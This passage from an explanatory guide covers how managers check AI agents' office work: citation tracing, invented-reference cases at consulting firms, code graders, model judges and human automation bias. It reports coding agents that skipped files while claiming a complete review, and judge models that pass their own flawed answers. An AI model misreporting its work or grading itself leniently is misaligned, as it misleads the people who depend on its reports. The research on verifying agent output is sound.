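For the amounts that remain, auditors can use monetary-unit sampling, which picks dollars at random instead of lines. Suppose a fund reports total holdings of $100 million, including the false $26 million position. Each randomly chosen dollar has a 26 per cent chance of belonging to that position, so ten picks have a 95 per cent chance of including it, compared with 2 per cent for ten lines picked at random from 500.

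This method is more likely to select amounts that are too high. It is unlikely to select one that is far too low, and it can't select one that is missing. To find the twelve missing ledger lines, the manager has to choose lines in the ledger and look for them in the workbook. The row count and the tie-out check the whole file for missing lines.

### Tracing the claims in a report

In a written report, the reviewer marks the statements that the recommendation depends on, such as the size of a market or what a regulation requires, and checks that the source for each one exists and supports it. The reviewer has to open the source to confirm that it supports the statement. According to OpenAI, a user of ChatGPT's desktop app can highlight a claim and ask for its source. This is a quick way to find the page, but the user still has to read it.

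#### How often the citations hold up

Research agents are now much better at finding a relevant page than at reporting what is on it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, gave 14 models research questions and tested every citation in the resulting reports. A program checked whether each link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts. The table shows some of the results.

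| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

At Opus 4.6's rate, a report with 40 citations would have about 18 that fail the last test. A reviewer who only checks that a few links lead to sensible pages would miss these failures.

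These rates may be too harsh. The judge counted a fact as unsupported if the page didn't mention it or if the case was unclear. When several sentences came before a single link, the program also treated the link as a source for all of them, although the model may have cited it only for the last. Onweller and colleagues checked 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to align it with human judgment, but they don't report how often the judge and humans still disagreed. The models tested are also older than those in today's office agents, and newer models may do better.

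A longer search made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Opus 4.6, though the links stayed just as good. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. The experiment covered only two models, but the drop is large enough to make a long bibliography a poor sign of quality. A manager can ask for fewer sources, with the exact passage and page number beside each important claim, which also makes checking faster.

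#### Links and references that never existed

Some cited sources do not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents, mostly from 2025, gave in answers to research questions. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses led to no page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These addresses probably never existed, though a few may have, because the archive is incomplete.

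Agents that search in many steps invented 10.7 per cent of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 per cent for models that do a quick search. Nearly all of this difference came from Google's research agent, which invented 13.3 per cent, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 per cent. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were to pages that had once existed, so a reviewer who finds a dead link should look it up in a web archive before concluding that the agent invented it.

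References without a link take more work to check. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained faulty references, even though three or more reviewers had read each paper. Some references were completely invented. Others were based on real papers but had a reworded title, an extra author or a guessed first name in place of an initial. A reviewer who recognises the author's name may not look any further, so it is safer to search for the exact title.

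One invented reference is a good reason to check every other reference in the document. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that Columbia University's School of Nursing audited 500,000 science and engineering papers. A program flagged 1,135 references in 619 of the papers as fabricated, and experts who reviewed 400 of these references confirmed 86 per cent. More than a third of the flagged references were in just 27 papers.

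### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented case of such errors in office work is a report that the consulting firm Deloitte delivered to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations in July 2025. The department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind its rules for people on welfare benefits. In August 2025 a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found in the report.

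Emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released describe the report's errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. She confirmed that neither exists, although she had written a book and several blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to another academic also seemed to be invented. A fourth source was real, but the report gave the wrong title. The report used it to support a point about modular system design, but according to the journalist, the article argues against excessive conditions on benefits. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised version also removed made-up quotations attributed to a federal court judge.

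Which AI tool caused the errors is less clear than most coverage suggested. According to Accounting Times, the revised report disclosed the use of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted on its own Microsoft Azure account. But the department had agreed to those tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte said in a letter to the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The released letters don't name the tool used for those two jobs.

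Nobody checked the formatted footnotes, perhaps because formatting seems low-risk. But a language model completing a citation can invent plausible details to fill the gaps. An office agent asked to "tidy up the references" in a finished report could do the same, so the reviewer should compare the new list with the old one.

The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. In October, the firm apologised and acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). It maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true if the findings rested on the analysis of the system, but a client can't easily tell which conclusions depended on the false sources.

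### Later cases

A second Deloitte case emerged within weeks. The firm's health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador attributed nonexistent studies to real researchers, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* reports that the plan contained at least four such citations and cost C$1.6 million.

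GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, reported most of the cases in 2026. In May it said that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada study of loyalty programmes were to sources that don't exist. One was a report supposedly by the consulting firm McKinsey, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. EY took the study down. In August GPTZero found doubtful citations in four PwC Middle East reports. PwC replied that it expects all staff to follow its quality controls, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*.

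GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* gives a verdict on each of the 45 citations in KPMG's report on AI agents in customer service. GPTZero checked separately whether a source matching the citation exists and whether it supports the claim. Only five citations accurately identified a real source. Of those, one fully supported its claim, two partly supported it and two didn't support it. Some citations with a wrong title still led to a source that supported the claim. A reviewer who makes only one of these checks will misjudge some citations.

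The unsupported claims often had a source on the right subject. The source for a claim about AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN does mention agents, but they are human customer service staff, which a checker would only discover by reading the page. The source for a claim that a Japanese railway uses AI agents to predict disruption was a press release from 2019, years before such products were on sale, so a checker could catch that error from the date alone.

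KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about them, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. Nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used or how much of the report the system produced (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1563*, 2026).

In November GPTZero rejected 15 of the 89 sources in an Accenture report on AI in Africa. The Swedish article *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, in Dagens PS, describes errors that anyone could have checked. Three of the references lead only to an organisation's home page, and the report places Ghana 47th in an index of how ready governments are for AI, when the index ranks it 141st. Accenture blames human error and says there is no evidence of AI hallucination, according to TechRadar's *Accenture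 accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. The company is correcting the report. GPTZero acknowledges that its analysis doesn't prove that AI wrote the text.

In these cases, large firms with formal review procedures released reports with errors that outsiders found by looking up the reports' sources. In every case that Dagens PS lists, someone outside the firm found the problem. The cases don't show how often AI errors get into published reports, because they include only errors that someone noticed, and GPTZero benefits from finding them. None of the sources on these cases says that the firms used an office agent.

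### Checking a slide deck

A slide can contain the right text and still be unreadable. The manager should export the deck to PDF, or run it as a slide show, and look at every slide at full size. Thumbnails are too small to check for text that runs off the edge, a chart that covers a table, or a font that the recipient's computer has replaced. Hidden slides and speaker notes don't appear in a slide show, so the manager should check them separately before the deck goes to a client.

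The manager then checks that the charts match the data. In PowerPoint, "Edit Data" opens the small workbook that holds a chart's data, and the manager compares its values with those in the budget workbook. If the chart is only a picture, the manager has to compare the labels by eye. Agents sometimes correct a workbook after making the slides, so the two can disagree even if they matched when the slides were made. The quickest way to find these mismatches is to tick off every number on the slides against the workbook, including those in headlines.

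A chart with the right data can still mislead. Suppose a bar chart shows planned spending of $120,000 and actual spending of $134,000 on an axis that starts at $115,000. The second bar is nearly four times as tall as the first, although actual spending is only 12 per cent higher. The manager should also check that each chart supports its headline. If the headline is "Advertising drove the overspend", the chart should show that advertising accounts for most of the $14,000.

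### Comparing an edited file with the original

When an agent edits an existing document, the manager can read the new version to check that it makes sense, but has to compare it with the original to find what was removed, because a missing paragraph leaves no visible gap. The manager therefore needs a copy from before the run.

Counting the document's parts is a good first check. If the agent was supposed to change one payment term in a contract with 62 clauses, 14 tables and 30 footnotes, the new version should have the same number of each. Word's Compare function can then mark every difference between the two files. It is more reliable than the agent's own tracked changes, because an agent that edits a file with code can alter text without tracking it.

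The manager sorts the differences into those the brief asked for, those that follow from the requested changes and those that nobody requested. If the brief was to extend a contract's payment period from 30 to 45 days, a new date in the payment schedule follows from that. Changing "shall" to "may" in the liability clause is an unrequested change that turns a duty into an option, though the agent may have meant to improve the style. Reading a comparison that shows three changes to a contract takes a minute and can prevent a serious mistake.

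Sometimes the comparison marks nearly everything because the agent has rewritten the whole document. It is then usually quicker to reject the file and ask for the edit again, telling the agent to leave all other text unchanged. If the manager wanted a full rewrite, they can at least list the names, numbers, dates and obligations in the original and look for each one in the new version.

Some business editions of Office include Spreadsheet Compare, which shows the differences between two versions of a workbook. Without it, the manager can add a sheet whose formulas test whether each cell in the new version equals the same cell in the old one, though this works only if the rows haven't moved. The manager also needs to compare the formulas themselves, because if the agent has replaced one with its current value, the cell will look the same but won't update when its inputs change. PowerPoint's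 Compare function doesn't show every kind of change to a chart, so the manager still has to look at the charts.

After several rounds of editing, the reviewer should compare the latest version with the first one as well as the previous one. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, most of the damage came from a few large losses, and comparing the round-four version with the round-three version won't show what was lost in round three. A file that people update every month needs the same kind of comparison. The inputs, dates and results should differ between November's workbook and December's, and any other difference needs an explanation.

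## Using software or a second AI to check the work

A program can do several of the checks in the previous section in seconds, such as comparing the workbook's total with the ledger's. It applies a rule the same way every time but finds only the faults it was written to find. Other checks, such as whether a source supports a claim, require reading, and a manager may want an AI to do those. The agent can review its own files before it finishes, or a separate model can act as a judge and look for faults. The agent already has the sources at hand, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. A separate judge starts without the agent's assumptions, but it is also a language model and may fail in similar ways.

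### Rules that run as code

Zhou and colleagues use code to grade all 100 tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal. They rejected human graders as slow and expensive. They also rejected an AI judge, because scores from before and after a switch to a newer model might not be comparable.

The code is based on a rubric that a language model drafts from the task and its files. Experts remove vague criteria, add missing ones and give each a weight of 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on how much work meeting it would take a person. A coding agent turns the rubric into a program, then looks for mismatches between the two. Experts review the program's logic criterion by criterion before the agent writes a corrected version. The finished programs check 2,228 criteria, or about 22 per task.

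Experts also mark some of the agents' files by hand and compare their marks with the program's. The table shows how Zhou and colleagues deal with disagreements. Its examples from the budget variance are invented.

| Cause of the disagreement | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program has a bug | Correct the program | It reads a total in thousands as a total in dollars |
| The criterion is unclear | Rewrite the criterion | "Explain large gaps" doesn't say how large |
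| Experts interpret the criterion differently | Agree on a standard | One expert accepts rounded totals and another doesn't |
| There are several good ways to do the task | Make the program accept them all | The agent used a pivot table instead of formulas |

They repeat this until the marks are close enough, but they don't report how often the program and the experts agreed in the end.

Code can't judge whether a slide is persuasive or whether a summary stresses the right point. Zhou and colleagues therefore dropped subjective requirements that they couldn't evaluate reliably and rewrote others as conditions a program can check. For example, "The slide is easy to read" might become "no text below 14 points and no overlapping boxes", but a slide can meet both conditions and still be confusing. It is also hard to write checks for damage, because the request lists what the agent should do but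 nobody can list everything it might break.

This much preparation makes sense for a benchmark or a monthly report. For the budget variance, a short script could check that spending before the deposit adjustment equals $138,000, that the workbook accounts for all 412 ledger rows, that totals are formulas and that the source files haven't changed. The agent can write the script, but the manager should supply the rules, because otherwise the script may contain the same mistake as the workbook.

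The script itself needs testing. To test the programs that score DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues removed parts of documents and checked that the score fell in proportion. A manager can delete one ledger line from a copy of the workbook and run the script on that copy. If the script reports no problem, it isn't checking what the manager thinks it is.

### An agent reviewing its own files

Agents usually check their work, but they often miss errors or fail to repair the ones they find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents tried to verify 99.5 per cent of their complete solutions. When a check indicated an error, it was right 93 per cent of the time. However, many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents repaired only 49 per cent of the faulty solutions they had correctly identified. An agent's warning is therefore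 worth investigating, but the lack of one is little evidence that the work is correct.

Agents do better when they get feedback from outside the model on what is wrong. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) found that agents turning website designs into code recovered from 70 per cent of 590 errors. The rate was above 85 per cent for faults that produced a precise message, such as syntax errors. Most of the 590 errors were failed tool calls, which are much easier to notice than a wrong figure in a table. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged explicit errors in 91 per cent of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59 per cent.

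It also cites a result on coding agents that had to review a set of files. The agents skipped some files in 68 per cent of runs, and in 80 per cent of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. So in more than half of all runs, the user would have had no warning that the review was incomplete.

A final review can make the work worse. During the development of *Vestrum* (2026), a system that learns where an agent should check its work, one review step rewrote 82 of 120 finished answers, correcting 5 wrong answers but making 9 right ones wrong. A different step compared each note with its source while the agent was writing the note, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined.

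Self-review seems to help most when it gives the model new evidence. That would explain why GPT-5 did better on GDPval when told to inspect images of its files, since an image can show overlapping elements that weren't visible in the code. For the budget variance, "compare each amount with the ledger as you enter it" is a better instruction than "double-check everything at the end".

### A second agent that acts as the client

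In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave each worker agent an independent critic. The critic reviewed the deliverable as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The worker revised until the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out.

The Center says this loop improves results and turns extra spending into better deliverables. But it publishes no comparison of the same model with and without the critic. The runs also had more time and software than earlier ones, so we can't tell from the rise in scores how much the critic contributed.

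The critic's approval is weak evidence that a file is usable. The Center set the budget so that most projects would finish before reaching it, yet human judges rejected 84 per cent of Fable 5's deliverables. In many projects, then, the critic must have approved work that a client would have rejected.

In experiments on programming tasks reported in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), independent review raised accuracy on one benchmark by 9.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the best design without it. On another benchmark the gains were nearly equal, at 6.6 and 6.2 points. Independent review cost less on both. Reviewers helped more when they examined the changes the agent had made than when they read the record of its run. A manager who uses a second AI should therefore give it the brief, the sources and the finished files, but not the first agent's account of its work.

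*VeriHarness* (2026) applies a similar idea to reports and spreadsheets without a second model or an answer key. The same model produces several versions and then checks them against the evidence. It looks into claims on which the versions disagree and also challenges claims on which they all agree, because the versions may share a mistake.

### Why a model judge did not replace human graders

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges of the Remote Labor Index with an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It set a single threshold so that, on four older systems, the agent's overall acceptance rate matched the human judges', and then used the agent to judge two newer models.

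| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At these rates, across 240 projects, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and the judge accepted 43. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15, people would still have rejected the other 28, so about two thirds of the judge's approvals would be wrong.

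The judge's ranking of the models still agreed closely with the human results (rank correlation 0.90). A company could therefore use such a judge to compare two products on the same tasks, but not to decide whether a particular file can go to a client.

According to the Center, the judge failed because checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. To detect GPT-5.5's fake bathroom render, for example, the judge would have to operate the software and inspect the 3D model. The tuning may also have contributed. The older systems produced so little acceptable work that matching their overall acceptance rate didn't test how the judge would treat newer work that looks better but is still unusable.

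#### Agreement with experts

The automated grader for GDPval comes closer to human judgment, though it has the easier task of judging which of two files is better. Patwardhan and colleagues score agreement as 1 when two graders give the same verdict and as 0.5 when only one calls a tie. On this measure, the grader agreed with experts 65.7 per cent of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent. Picking the winner by coin toss would score 50 per cent, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. It was less reliable on the work of capable OpenAI models, and OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when they required internet access.

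Small changes in a long document are harder to judge. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well nearly 10,000 edited documents preserved the meaning of the original, then compared its ratings with scores from their own programs. The rank correlation was 0.63 overall, but it fell to 0.47 for documents within 20 per cent of the original's length, where missing text was no longer an obvious sign of damage. At 0.47, the ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. Simple measures of overlapping text did almost as well, with correlations of about 0.40. GPT-5.4 tended to overrate the documents a manager most needs to find, those that looked like the original but contained serious errors.

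#### Judges with an answer key

A judge in a benchmark often has help that an office user can't provide. In DAYJOB's fund task, for example, the judge has a rubric that identifies the wrong share price and explains why it is wrong. Finley and colleagues also allow the judge at least 40 minutes per attempt. A manager who asks a second AI to "check these reports" doesn't give it the answer, and usually doesn't give it that much time.

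Specific criteria from someone who knows the work are a partial substitute. When Gupta and Chandwani replaced eight AI-written criteria with four from experts, agreement among three model judges rose from 0.46 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Having fewer criteria may also have helped. On individual runs, however, the judges' agreement with a human expert was only 0.08 for the finished website and 0.06 for the way the agent worked. These figures are uncertain because only one expert took part, but they show that model judges can agree with each other and still disagree with a person.

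### When two checkers miss the same errors

If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, 20 per cent get past both and the second checker adds nothing. In general, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is the correlation between their misses.

The last column of the table shows the chance that a file still contains a serious error after both checkers have passed it. The calculation assumes that three files in four start with one serious error, which is close to the best model's result under DAYJOB's strict marking, and that the checkers never raise a false alarm.

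| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Chance that a file passed by both contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 38% |

Several studies suggest that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. When two models both get a multiple-choice question with three wrong options wrong, they would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement than that. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Two leading models from different developers may therefore share more mistakes than users would expect.

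*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

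For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A second AI may therefore be more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them by vote. If two models give different figures for marketing's overspend, the manager knows to check the overspend against the ledger.

The overlap also varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined cases where at least one of two models was wrong. Both models gave the same wrong answer in 2 per cent of these cases for one pair and 47 per cent for another. All this evidence comes from forecasts and exam-style questions, so putting these numbers straight into the table would not give a reliable estimate of the risk for a workbook. A company can measure the overlap on its own files by planting known errors in a few old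 ones and counting how many both checkers miss.

### Judges that favour their own family

A checker may also be more lenient towards work by the same model, or by another from the same developer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can verify, so that real differences in quality couldn't explain the result. When an answer failed a criterion, some of the models used as judges were over 50 per cent more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 20 per cent of other models' failures would pass more than 30 per cent of its own. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

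Not all judges show this preference. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controlled for answer quality, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, and that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. Without such controls, a judge can look biased when its family's work really is better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

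Hiding the name of the model that did the work helps very little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that it removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. A manager who used Claude Cowork for the budget variance would do better to have another developer's model check the result, if company rules allow a second supplier to see the ledger. A new session of the same product is still better than the original agent because it starts without the earlier conversation, but it has the same model's tendencies.

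### Which checks to automate

The table divides the work by how well each method can do it.

| Check | Best done by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Files open, have the right format and leave the originals unchanged | Code | Run the same script after every run |
| Totals, row counts and formulas follow stated rules | Code | Take the expected values from the source files, not from the agent |
| Links work | Code | List dead links for someone to look up |
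| Slides have no overlaps or cut-off text | A second AI, then a person | Have the AI inspect images of the slides, then look through the final deck |
| Sources support the claims | A second AI, then a person | Have the AI quote the passage for each claim, then read those behind the recommendation |
| The premise is sound | A second AI, then a person | Ask the AI for facts that contradict the request, then decide whether they matter |
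| Decisive figures have the right source and unit | A person | Trace each one to the original document |
| The recommendation makes sense for this reader and this decision | A person | Read the deliverable without the closing message |

Software checks should run first, because they cost almost nothing and can reject a broken file before anyone spends time on it. The second AI should then list problems, with their locations and the evidence, without editing the files. If it edits them, it may spoil correct work, and the manager will have a new version to check.

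A person still has to check the figures that decisions depend on against their sources, because a script and a second AI can both miss an error like the wrong share price in the fund reports.

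## Human review, sign-off and repeated tasks

People miss errors too, even when they look at every cell. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) covers nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets and found, on average, 60 per cent of the errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reviews earlier experiments in which people working alone examined every formula and found 50 to 60 per cent of the errors researchers had planted.

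By contrast, people get 95 to 98 per cent of formulas right when they write them, so finding a mistake seems harder than avoiding one. Omissions, like the missing ledger lines in the budget workbook, are common in people's work too. In two experiments, omissions accounted for 31 and 53 per cent of the errors people made when building spreadsheets.

### People checking finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people checking code from an AI agent. Each person did six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a fault that the test didn't detect in two. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

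They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39 per cent. After 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its solution. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Tests without a refund would miss this fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the fault but didn't realise what the result meant.

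Nobody in this study checked an office file, but an experiment registered in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) comes closer. Managers in finance and human resources reviewed documents, such as budgets and job descriptions, that contained planted errors. The researchers told each manager that the drafts came from either an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the label made little difference for most managers. But about 23 per cent worked for organisations that already list AI agents on their organisation charts, and among them, calling the AI an employee cut error detection by about 16 per cent.

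Doctors already review documents that AI has drafted. Across the 960 notes of clinic visits in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, they changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 14.9 per cent of the notes untouched. Some of the untouched notes may have been correct, so these figures don't measure how many errors the doctors caught. *For the record*, a review of such systems, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Doctors may do well at this because they remember the appointment. A manager reading an agent's summary of forty interviews has no such memory to compare it with.

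### Automation bias and short answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people make a single judgment instead of checking a file.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

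Reviewers can also correct a mistake less fully when they think AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a wrong score and told them that either AI or a person had given the score. When the score was too harsh, 22 per cent more unfairness remained after the teachers' review if the score was attributed to AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

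In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 73 per cent correctly with the usual record of the agent's steps, and 77 per cent with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A neat list of completed checks may therefore reassure a manager without helping to find errors.

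Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas five of the nine that did used paid online workers with little stake in the result. People can also trust AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that participants in a fact-checking experiment gave AI predictions too little weight overall but made less effort when the AI was confident. Although the radiologists were experts too, a finance manager who knows the department's ledger may do better than most of these participants.

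### Colleagues also make mistakes

People also make spreadsheet errors, although nobody checks a trusted colleague's workbook as closely as an agent's is meant to be checked. At the accuracy people achieve in experiments, a workbook with 100 separately written formulas would have two to five wrong ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), 44 spreadsheets that people had built for one exercise contained 97 errors. Professional review isn't a reliable safeguard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which 203 peer reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent of them didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

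A fair comparison is therefore between the agent's errors and those that get through a company's current process, rather than with zero errors. If a company finds that the agent makes serious errors no more often than its staff, it has no reason to check the agent's work more closely than theirs. If both make too many, it should check both more closely.

Until a company has made that comparison, it has reasons to be more careful with the agent than with a colleague. A manager usually knows which colleague is careless with dates, and can ask a colleague how they got a number. An agent also produces files much faster, so the same error rate means more errors in a week. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) adds that AI may make fewer typing mistakes but can repeat a wrong formula everywhere that formula is used.

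More than one in four executives surveyed by the software company Workiva said that AI errors had appeared in information that reached boards or outside audiences, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

### What helps reviewers find more

**Forming an expectation first.** Before opening the workbook, the manager can write down roughly how much marketing overspent and which accounts were probably responsible. Any large difference between this estimate and the workbook then needs an explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested methods that make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, such as having them decide before they see its answer. These methods reduced overreliance more than the AI's explanations did. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that participants gave the lowest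 ratings to the methods that worked best, so a company may have to require the written estimate.

Reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate from a tissue sample before they saw the AI's. Across 560 assessments, AI advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones. These experiments tested single judgments, so it's uncertain how much judging first would help with a whole workbook.

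**Practising on planted errors.** Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent faults, up from 28 per cent. They targeted their checks better but didn't check more often. Part of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

A company can plant errors to test its human reviewers as well as its AI checkers. Finding three out of five suggests a detection rate of 60 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, which is hard, so the best choices are mistakes the agent has made before, such as a wrong unit or missing rows.

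A second reviewer can find errors that the first missed. In software inspection, people working alone find 40 to 60 per cent of errors and groups find 70 to 80 per cent, according to *Thinking is Bad*. Three independent reviewers who each found half the errors would together find 88 per cent, so people, like AI models, probably overlook some of the same things. It may help to give reviewers different jobs, such as having one trace the figures while the other looks for facts that contradict the recommendation.

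An AI can take one of these jobs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 72 student projects in which AI agents reliably caught technical and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Adding AI to a human team doesn't always help, though. AI-assisted teams did no better than human-only teams at assessing whether social science findings could be reproduced (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*).

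**Reviewers may catch more errors when they have less to check at once.** Software inspectors find fewer errors when they rush or when an inspection goes on too long. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, though some of the extra time went into the repair. These findings don't establish how many files a person can safely review per day, but they do suggest asking for a five-page report instead of thirty pages, and not leaving the review until ten minutes before the meeting.

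### Who answers for the result

In practice, the person or firm that delivers a document has to answer for it. Deloitte refunded part of its fee for the Australian report that contained invented sources. According to their documentation, OpenAI and Microsoft rely on users to check files and approve actions. A company should also read its contract with the agent's maker to see who bears the loss if a file is wrong.

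Lawyers have the most explicit guidance. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and guidance in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina direct lawyers to understand what generative AI can and can't do before they use it for clients. So a lawyer who files invented citations can no longer easily plead ignorance of the technology. In one case, lawyers made the error worse by trying to hide how they had produced the citations.

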